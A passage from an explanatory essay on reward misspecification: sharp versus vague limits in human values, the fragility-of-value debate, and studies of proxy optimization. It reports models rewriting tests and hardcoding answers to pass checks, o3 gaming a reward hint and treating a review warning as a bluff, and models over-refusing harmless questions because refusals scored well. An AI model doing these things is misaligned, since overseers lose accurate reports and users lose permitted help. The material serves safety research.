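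A hard constraint allows the highest reward but requires the most exact knowledge of where the penalty region begins. A quantilizer can work without this knowledge, but it requires a base policy that is already fairly safe. Asking a judge requires the least knowledge in advance, since the judge only has to recognize the penalty region.

The cautious methods seem to sacrifice little reward here because the edge is at 7. If the reward kept rising to 10, stopping at 6 would give up 4 points. Stopping is better on average only if the chance of a 20-point drop before 10 is above 20%, or above 2% for a 200-point drop.

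In the comments on *Defeating Goodhart*, Wei Dai objected that an agent that never resolved its uncertainty could waste an astronomical amount by serving values that people might have but don't, and that it might also resist being changed later. People would then need a reliable way to shut it down, and its safety would depend mostly on that. Armstrong replied that he would accept a known loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially if human values have diminishing returns. If they do, wasting part of a very large supply of resources would harm people much less than the amount wasted suggests.

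## Do human values have sharp boundaries?

The true reward in the running example has a cliff at exactly x = 7. Whether human values have cliffs like this is partly an ethical question, and people use the word "limit" in ethics to mean different things. It can mean an absolute prohibition, a prohibition that gives way when enough is at stake, or a limit with no exact edge, and each needs a different toy function.

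### Prohibitions, thresholds and vague limits

Suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting the organs. Deontologists, who think some choices are wrong even when they have the best results, say the surgeon must not do it. For some of them, no number of patients would change the answer. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) gives the example of Catholic moral theology, which traditionally forbids the intentional killing of an innocent person without exception.

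A finite penalty can't enforce a rule like this if the benefits of breaking it have no upper limit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions two alternatives. A *lexicographic ordering* ranks options by compliance with the rule first and uses everything else only to break ties. *Constrained maximization* picks the best option among those that obey the rule. If every option breaks the rule, only the lexicographic ordering can still rank them.

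The running example comes close to an absolute prohibition because its rewards are bounded. The best outcome past the edge is worth −10 and the worst one before it is worth 0, so no gain past the edge makes up for crossing it. The example doesn't prohibit all risk of crossing, though, since a 5% chance can still be worth taking.

Some prohibitions depend on how an outcome comes about, so they can't be drawn as boundaries in the space of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) discusses a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. Many people would turn it onto a track where it kills one, but would not push a bystander in front of it. Either way one person dies and five live, so a reward function that depends only on the death toll can't allow one act and forbid the other. A penalty of 20 for each killing would also favor committing one killing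 to prevent two, which many deontologists reject. To represent such rules, the experimenter has to include actions, and perhaps intentions, in the description of an outcome.

Other limits give way when enough is at stake. It's wrong to break a promise to meet a friend for lunch because you got a better lunch offer, but not because an injured stranger needs a lift to the hospital. *Threshold deontology* applies this pattern to grave wrongs. On this view, for example, a person may not torture someone to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand.

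In one version, the threshold rises in proportion to the wrong. If b is the benefit, w the size of the wrong and k a constant, the act is permissible when b > kw, and maximizing b − kw gives the same verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this kind of equivalence as a problem, because it threatens to turn deontology into a weighted form of consequentialism. But it also means that small errors do little harm, because the two options are about equally good near the threshold, even though the verdict flips there. If the wrong is as bad as losing 1,000 lives and the proxy puts the figure at 990, maximizing the proxy means committing the wrong to save 995 lives, and the loss is equivalent to only 5 lives.

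In another version, the threshold is fixed and only the consequences count past it, so the reward itself jumps. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, the act is forbidden when it would save 999 people and worth nearly 1,000 lives when it would save 1,000. It's hard to justify that number over 900 or 2,000, and the encyclopedia describes an odd consequence. If 999 people are in danger, it may be permissible to endanger one more, so that killing an innocent person to save them all meets the threshold. An optimizer would look for moves like that, but it would gain nothing from them if it were maximizing b − kw over the whole plan, because the extra person was safe to begin with.

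Many everyday limits have no exact cutoff. It is fine to phone a friend at nine in the evening but not at three in the morning, yet there is no minute at which it becomes wrong. The philosopher Sud discusses a more serious case from Miriam Schoenfield. It is impermissible to amputate someone's arm to save one other person's life and permissible to do it to save a billion, but there seems to be no number in between at which the answer changes.

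In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty describes three explanations of such cases. On the epistemic account, there is an exact edge that we can't locate. On the semantic account, our use of words like "wrong" never settled where the edge is. On the metaphysical account, the world itself leaves it unsettled. Schoenfield defends the metaphysical account for people who believe in objective moral facts, while Sud argues that these people can accept a purely semantic one.

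The epistemic account fits the running example best, since it implies a real edge that a learner can be uncertain about. But Dougherty points out that if a tiny difference can make an act impermissible, permissibility may matter less than we thought. If so, the drop at the edge should be smaller than 20 points. Hawthorne's *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) defends the epistemic account against several recent objections.

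Suppose the edge is somewhere from 6 to 8, with every position equally likely. The expected reward in that band is

$$x - 10(x - 6)$$

If the harm instead grows steadily from 0 to 20 points across the band, the true reward follows the same curve as the expected reward with a hidden edge. An optimizer that maximizes expected reward therefore stays at 6 in both cases. But at x = 7 the gradual harm gives −3 for certain, while the hidden edge gives either 7 or −13. Small errors in the proxy also lose much less reward when the harm is gradual. A proxy that starts the slope at 6.01 instead of 6 loses 0.09 points, compared with 19.99 for a cliff misplaced by the same distance.

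If the semantic or metaphysical account is right, neither 7 nor −13 is the correct reward at x = 7. The toy example then needs a family of reward functions, one for each acceptable position of the boundary. Staying at x = 6 earns a reward of 6 under all of them, which is at most 2 points below the best possible reward.

### Does a slight error lose everything?

The claim that value is fragile, which goes back to Yudkowsky, concerns more than whether values have sharp boundaries. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, doubted that even a slight error in describing what is good would lose everything. She also pointed out that an AI system might not take over abruptly. If people can keep modifying it, the outcome depends on how strongly its errors push the future away from good outcomes and how fast people can correct them.

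John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that "distance" has no meaning until someone says how to measure it. Two outcomes that are close in human concepts may be far apart in a neural network's representation, and vice versa. For example, two contracts that differ only by the word "not" are nearly identical as text but opposite in meaning. Values that are smooth in human concepts can therefore be jagged in a machine's. The hill 7 − (x − 7)² is smooth in x, but if the machine measures outcomes on a scale where a step of 0.01 moves x by 2, an error of 0.01 from the peak lowers the value from 7 to 3.

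Rohin Shah answered that machine learning seems good at learning which things are similar, as it has done for images and speech. Wentworth replied that the learned similarities are useful for prediction but needn't match human ones, and that nobody could check whether they did. He accepted that a vision model with richer data would probably learn the human concept of a tree. He didn't expect the same for values, partly because values concern situations that never arise and partly because people disagree about them far more than about trees.

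Shah was predicting what training would probably produce, while Wentworth thought a safety argument was useless unless someone could verify it. A person could therefore accept Shah's prediction and still refuse to rely on it.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought the debate was underspecified. In his view, fragility measures how sensitive the value of an outcome is to a change in what a system is aiming for. It can't be determined without specifying both the change, or *perturbation*, and the *dynamics*, meaning everything that turns the system's aims into an outcome. We can illustrate this by varying the error and the optimizer separately in the running example. The table gives the true reward, and the quantilizer chooses at random from the top tenth of outcomes from 0 to 10.

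| Error in the proxy | Maximizer | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6.5 |
| Edge at 6.99 | 6.99 | 6.49 |
| Edge at 7.01 | −12.99 | 6.31 |
| No edge at all | −10 | −10.5 |

With the edge at 7.01, value is fragile under the maximizer but not under the quantilizer. If the proxy leaves out the edge, value is fragile under both.

Wentworth preferred to leave the dynamics out and ask which measures of distance make values fragile. The relevant measure then depends on the scenario. If one AI system quickly takes control, outcomes are close when that system treats them as similar. If AI-run companies compete with each other, outcomes with similar profits might count as close.

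He sketched what an answer could look like. Near the best outcome, a smooth reward curves downward, steeply in some directions and gently in others. If an error shifts the optimizer's choice by a distance δ in a direction with curvature λ, the loss is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$$

For the earlier hill, with a curvature of 2, a shift of 0.2 barely lowered the score. With a curvature of 2,000, the same shift would lower it by 40 points. Errors are therefore harmless if the optimizer can only move in directions with low curvature. Wentworth said the sketch had many problems. One is that it can't describe a jump, where curvature is undefined. Turner agreed with the general formulation but hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find. Cross and colleagues have since proved some. In Turner's terms, their perturbations are proxies that disagree with the true reward on a small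 share of outcomes, and their dynamics include every optimizer.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two independent claims that people often conflate. The first is that strongly optimizing for values slightly different from yours leads to a future that is poor by your values. The second is that people with slightly different psychologies would end up with different values after careful reflection. A toy model with a fixed true reward can test only the first claim, because it doesn't include reflection.

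Carlsmith also noted that if two sets of values differ slightly, fragility should work in both directions. In the running example, it doesn't. Someone whose edge is at 7 gets −12.99 from the favorite outcome of someone whose edge is at 7.01, but the second person loses only 0.01 from the first person's favorite. If their values were smooth hills with different peaks, the losses would be symmetric but small. He thought the optimization probably has to be fairly extreme for the argument to work. An AI system with a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave much like an honest one until it searches among very unusual options.

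### Is there one true reward?

The fragility debate mostly assumes that human values are definite enough for a reward function to get them wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reward functions, and preferences themselves, are inadequate representations of human values. One problem is that the standard reward function scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, so it can't represent the value of keeping a promise unless the description of the present includes the earlier promise.

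Another problem is that some options are hard to compare. One example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. No pair of rewards can describe this. If both options had a reward of 7, for instance, a small raise in the new country would settle the choice, but in practice the person may remain just as torn. Dougherty suggests that such comparisons may be vague in the same way as the word "kitten".

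One repair is to give each option a range of values instead of a single number. If staying is worth between 5 and 8 and moving between 4 and 9, neither is clearly better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list such ranges among several promising representations, but they object more fundamentally that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose. In their account, a person first judges the options by distinct standards, such as freedom and security, then tries to put those judgments on a common scale, and then decides. A strict limit might come from the second step. If so, it could depend on the context and may not exist until someone has to choose.

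They conclude that reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. Elsewhere, they say, AI systems should follow standards that fit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people affected would negotiate these standards. This would change what a system has to learn, but it could still learn the standards wrongly.

### A boundary that nobody has drawn yet

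Armstrong's egg-and-cube robot has contradictory and incomplete preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* tries to combine them into a single reward function. The robot gives answers of varying strength when someone rephrases a question, so the method averages them. The robot never compares a blue egg on the conveyor belt with one on the floor, so the method gives blue eggs on the belt the same average value as blue eggs on the floor. This makes some places on the belt count as good, contrary to common sense. The robot also has a preference about its preferences, which is that only the bins should matter, and applying it removes the belt values.

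The purple cubes are a harder problem because the robot's past behavior is consistent with several boundaries. Armstrong describes three ways to continue. The robot could ignore purple objects, which requires the sharp boundary described earlier. It could treat a purple cube as partly red and scale the reward to match, which makes the boundary gradual. Or it could put purple cubes and purple eggs in two spare bins, which creates new categories. All three give the same results for the red cubes and blue eggs the robot has already sorted, so more examples of those would not help it choose between them.

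The choice also affects how much reward a cautious robot should give up to avoid unfamiliar things. Suppose strange objects appear on the belt and a button stops them from coming. If only the bins matter and the robot can ignore whatever it doesn't recognize, it gains nothing by pressing the button. But if it loses points whenever a red cube leaves on the belt, and it isn't sure whether a strange object counts as a red cube, the button may be worth pressing.

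In episode 18 of the podcast *AXRP*, Armstrong calls the general problem *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where the features that defined it no longer occur together. In his example, an AI system learns from pictures of smiling people labeled "happy" and unsmiling people labeled "sad," with the label written on the picture. Later it gains the ability to change the writing. Expression and text always matched in the training data, so the data don't show which one the reward depends on. Armstrong wants the system to notice that the two can now differ and produce several candidate rewards.

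Some concepts can be extended in more than one natural way. The old idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm things feel. Armstrong doesn't believe there is a "true essence of human value", and he thinks this means theory alone can't guarantee either success or failure. His favorite success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. But that example relies on hindsight, because a learner trained on the judgments of the men who signed the Declaration of Independence would probably have put women's votes on the wrong side of the boundary.

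### What depends on the shape of values

A researcher can accept all this and still use a fixed true reward, because measuring a learner's error requires a right answer, just as testing a scale requires a known weight. If a method can't recover a simple reward function that exists, it's unlikely to do better with values that are partly unsettled. This argument for a fixed reward is weaker for remedies that work by finding the boundary. In the earlier halving example, the second question was about 7.5, and it may have no correct answer if the boundary is vague from 6 to 8.

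In the running example, an error of 0.01 causes a loss of almost 20 points only because the true reward has a cliff. The cliff also makes the penalty hard to measure from comparisons when no outcomes lie in between. If human limits are mostly slopes or proportional thresholds, both problems shrink.

Other failures come from the proxy and would remain even if human values had no sharp boundaries. Neither Cross and colleagues' spike nor the HalfCheetah failures depended on a sharp drop in the true reward. Vague boundaries don't prevent the spike, because it can occur at an outcome that is bad wherever the boundary is. In the concentric-spheres experiment, the network made mistakes even though the gap between the spheres meant the exact boundary didn't matter.

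In the results about tradeoffs, the restaurant agent's proxy did harm without any sharp boundary. But calling that proxy wrong assumes a correct rate of exchange between meals and customer satisfaction, and incomparable values have no such rate.

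## Do the findings reappear in language models and robots?

A toy result can show that a failure is possible, that a particular mechanism causes it, or that it has a certain size or frequency. Each claim needs different evidence from larger systems. One clear case can show that the failure is possible in those systems. To support a mechanism, researchers have to change the supposed cause and see the failure change with it. To support a claim about size or frequency, they have to measure the true reward on tasks and proxies that were not selected for producing the failure.

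In the running example, the learner that saw only outcomes from 0 to 6 learned a proxy that fit its data perfectly but led to a true reward of −10, because the learner extended a straight line past the data. Both this kind of failure and its cause might well carry over to larger systems. The 17-point loss depends on a penalty chosen for illustration, so there is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

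### Better agents, worse outcomes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for such failures in simulations much more complex than a grid, covering highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, which gave a goal the wrong weight, measured it by the wrong quantity, or measured it in only some places. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward, which they had also written.

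For five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned a lower true reward. In one traffic simulation, the true goal included a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. The agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people on the ramp stuck.

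Comparing the two rewards on sample behavior would not have given a reliable warning, because in most cases they were strongly correlated, even in fully trained agents. This fits the earlier finding that a proxy's average accuracy is a poor predictor of the loss from maximizing it.

The count of five out of nine is weaker evidence, because it depends on the true rewards the researchers chose. For the diabetic patient, the proxy was health risk and the true reward was cost. Larger agents reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment loses money if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would gladly accept that extra expense. In Riverraid, larger agents trained on a proxy that rewarded staying alive without shooting were generally better at the real game.

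### Sudden behavior without a sharp edge

With four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward fell suddenly as agents grew. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*. They differ from sharp boundaries because the sudden change is in how an agent behaves as it becomes more capable, not in the true reward function.

A phase transition can occur without a sharp boundary. Suppose the true reward is 7 − x. The proxy has a hill of height 5 at x = 2 and another of height 6 at x = 8, and each falls away as the square of the distance from its peak. An agent that can reach outcomes only up to 6.9 picks 2 and gets a true reward of 5. An agent that can reach 7.1 picks 7.1 and gets a true reward of −0.1. Extending the agent's range by 0.2 moves its choice from 2 to 7.1, although neither reward function has a jump.

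A sharp boundary can also make the average true reward decline gradually. In the running example, it eventually fell as the optimizer chose the best of more and more candidates.

Language models also change their behavior suddenly while the reward function stays the same. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, a 2026 study, models trained on programming problems first tried and failed to rewrite the tests that determined their reward. After about 10 training steps they switched to solving the problems honestly, and after about 25 they found a way to cheat that worked. The pattern appeared in two models, with five random seeds each.

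*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar switch in text games that contain a checkable way to cheat. Three leading models often needed several games to discover the cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models never cheated in this setup.

Definitions can make such changes look sharper than they are. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which the model cheats in at least half of the sampled attempts. This definition gives a single step even if the rate of cheating rises gradually.

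### Teaching a language model one sharp category

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022) tried to train a language model to recognize one category with as few dangerous mistakes as possible. One model added a sentence to fan-fiction stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured.

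People had to decide what counted as an injury. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay about the project, describes eight pages of rules for borderline cases. Injuring a vampire counted, but injuring a zombie, a skeleton or an AI did not. The boundary was sharp because Redwood had drawn it, much as an experimenter draws the boundary in a toy reward function.

The researchers then paid contractors to find injuries that the classifier missed and trained it on those examples. Some contractors had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score.

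| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The two classifiers performed about the same on the ordinary test, although one was about twice as hard to fool. Random tests had the same weakness in the concentric-spheres experiment. The low error rate depended on a very cautious setting, which rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

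Adversarial training helped, as Christiano had expected, but it didn't remove every failure. In one remaining case, a character's eyes exploded during a gentle love scene, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%. The essay gives several possible explanations. Training may have run for too few rounds. The contractors, who were told to get low scores, may have written too many borderline cases and too few obvious ones. Some failures also looked like poor comprehension, as when the classifier failed to infer that a timer running out meant a crate had crushed someone's legs.

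The experiment can't separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. The difficulties with a realistic category led Daniel Ziegler to suggest a less ambitious toy task next, in which a model judges whether the parentheses in a string are balanced. That question has an exact answer and needs no rulebook.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing a proxy fails in language models. This would have required far too many human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) to stand in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labeled by this "gold" model, then optimized against these proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

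They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimized system's answers have moved from the original distribution. With d as its square root, the average gold reward when keeping the best of n answers followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α and β depend on the proxy. The curve rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

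The rise and fall match the running example. As Gao and colleagues point out, the earlier model of a proxy with independent bell-curve errors implies that more optimization always helps, so the measured decline rules it out as a full explanation.

Their curves are smooth, but they average over many prompts, which could hide sharp edges in the reward for any single prompt. Penalizing KL divergence during training had much the same effect as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the proxy on new human feedback slows the decline, but with diminishing gains.

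Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a toy model to predict a size. Each answer in it has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve, and the optimizer chooses using M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Letting K grow much beyond log M therefore adds risk but little benefit. The researchers tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noise-free labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

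The data support slow growth more firmly than this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, accounting for 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for the formula. In both studies, the gold model also only approximates what people want. If it makes the same mistake as the proxy, that mistake is scored as correct.

### Ambiguous cases and larger models

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The study's *reward hacking rate* is the share of a trained model's outputs that a larger AI model classifies as reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless question because refusals score well.

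The simplest reward in the study depended only on the form of an answer and favored refusals. With clear-cut cases, the hacking rate was 42.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 33.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one. With ambiguous cases, the rates rose to 48.1% and 39.3%.

Yao and colleagues describe this as a blind spot at decision boundaries. They use "boundary" to mean cases where it is unclear whether a request is safe, not a steep drop in the true reward. The result is therefore closer to the vague limits in ethics than to the cliff at x = 7. Ambiguous cases are presumably also harder for the judge, so its errors may account for part of the increase. Changing the reward had a larger effect, with checks against a reference answer cutting the smaller model's rate on clear cases from 42.6% to 25.5%.

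A stress test in the same study used a reward with a real jump. One exact refusal phrase earned 5 points, and every other response lost 1. Cross and colleagues used a similar spike in their proof, but put it on the worst outcome instead of a refusal. With one training algorithm, the hacking rate stayed at 67–68% whatever the model's size. With another, it fell from 67.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 45.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a spike evidently doesn't always have the same effect in practical training.

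The study is also evidence that more capable systems don't always exploit a flawed proxy more. With the simplest reward and clear cases, the hacking rate in the study fell to 18.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of overoptimization in language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But Armstrong's block-pushing robot exploited its proxy more when it planned further ahead, and many of Pan and colleagues' larger agents exploited theirs more than smaller ones did.

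*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists several such findings. They seem to conflict partly because some studies enlarged the system being trained and others enlarged the reward model. A larger system may be better at finding loopholes, while a larger reward model may have fewer of them. In the multimodal study, even the largest model gave worse answers than it had before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

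### Robots that seem to make progress

The robot reward models described earlier raised their scores while a robot knocked a lid into a bowl. In another case from Tian and colleagues, a robot spilled some nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and two of the three models kept increasing the reward during the spill.

This looks like the learner in the running example that saw only outcomes up to 6. In videos of successes, more movement toward the goal is nearly always better. One model did train on artificial failures, but these were altered videos of successes, which can't reproduce the ways real robots fail.

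A standard test, which checks whether a model's scores rise in the same order as the frames of an expert's video, can miss this problem. A model can pass by tracking progress while ignoring objects the robot knocks over. Tian and colleagues instead compared the models with people's rankings, because nobody had a true reward for each moment of the videos.

### A toy result that carried over

The best evidence for a mechanism comes from a toy built for language models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a file containing the test for the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or edit the files so that a wrong answer passed. The proxy reward was whether the test passed, and a separate program computed the true reward exactly.

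When the researchers trained eight models directly on the proxy, only two learned to cheat. They then had other models imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model before training them on the proxy in the same way. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, and about 1.2% of them were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had previously solved the puzzles honestly, now cheated 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheats from the imitation data, its cheating stayed near zero. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated even with the cheats included, so the mechanism doesn't work in every model.

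The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for a version specialized in code. In the toy, the models mostly rewrote the test, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their programs. Another AI model identified the cheats, and its agreement with people was moderate to substantial. The experiment covered fairly small models and single-step cheating, so it doesn't show how often larger systems cheat on long tasks.

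### Watching a model reason about reward

Researchers can also use a toy to measure a large system. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a short text task given to OpenAI's o3 model at different stages of its development. The prompt contains an instruction and a hint that an odd number will earn more reward. The *gaming rate* is how often the model follows the hint.

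The rate was higher late in the training to improve the model's capabilities than early on. It was lower again in the released version, which had probably gone through safety training by then. The model followed the hint when it was labeled a reward, but not when it was labeled something undesirable, such as a cost. Late in training, the model still sometimes followed the hint when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned. When warned in the prompt that people would review its reasoning, it often reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

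Commenters disagreed about what this shows. One argued that such obvious cheating suggests the model wants reward in the task at hand, since a model with hidden long-term aims would avoid giving itself away. Someone who worked on the research replied that the evidence isn't enough to tell these two kinds of model apart, because training at that stage had given the model little reason to avoid being caught. They added that its reasoning was so convoluted that it allowed almost any interpretation. They also thought it was unclear how much of the tendency the safety training had removed and how much it had only hidden.

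### Is evidence from toys too weak?

Even people who recommend particular reward designs concede that the evidence for them is weak, because it comes from toy models. A design can succeed in a small world because its inventor picked the right level of difficulty. Searching thousands of candidate reward functions in simulation doesn't solve this, because the search helps only if at least one candidate would be safe in a powerful system, and the simulation can't establish that.

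The usual reply is that large systems rarely have a known true reward. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the proxy in ordinary math training for language models is so close to the true reward that there is almost nothing to exploit. They add that large coding environments do have loopholes, but that judging the results there is expensive, requires discretion and happens inside private companies. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as gold models, AI judges or human rankings, which also make errors.

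This reply explains why researchers use toys, but it doesn't make a toy's numbers more reliable. How much a toy result counts depends on what it is supposed to prove. One toy can refute the claim that an accurate proxy is always safe, but no number of them can show that a reward design is safe everywhere, because that claim also covers situations nobody has simulated.

### Matched, contradicted and untested

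| Claim from toy settings | Evidence from larger systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests miss errors that a search finds | Ziegler and colleagues | Matched |
| Optimizing a proxy first raises, then lowers the true reward | Gao and colleagues | Matched, with a model as the true reward |
| The achievable gain grows slowly with more comparisons | Aouad and colleagues | Matched, with a model as the true reward |
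| A learner that sees few failures overrates them | Tian and colleagues | Matched for the proxy, with no optimizer tested |
| With bell-curve errors, more optimization always helps | Gao and colleagues | Contradicted as a full account |
| More capable systems exploit a proxy more | Pan and colleagues for, Yao and colleagues against | Contradicted as a general rule |
| A sharper drop in the true reward makes small errors costlier | None of these studies | Untested |
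| Comparisons hide the size of a large penalty | None of these studies | Untested |
| Ordinary training produces catastrophic proxies | None of these studies | Untested |

The claim that makes sharp boundaries important is among those still untested. Testing it would require making the true reward's edge steeper or gentler while keeping the learner's error the same. Redwood's project came closest to having a sharp edge in a realistic task, but it did not vary that edge, and the people searching for failures were looking for missed injuries, not maximizing a reward. The stress test in the multimodal study had a jump in the proxy rather than in the true reward.
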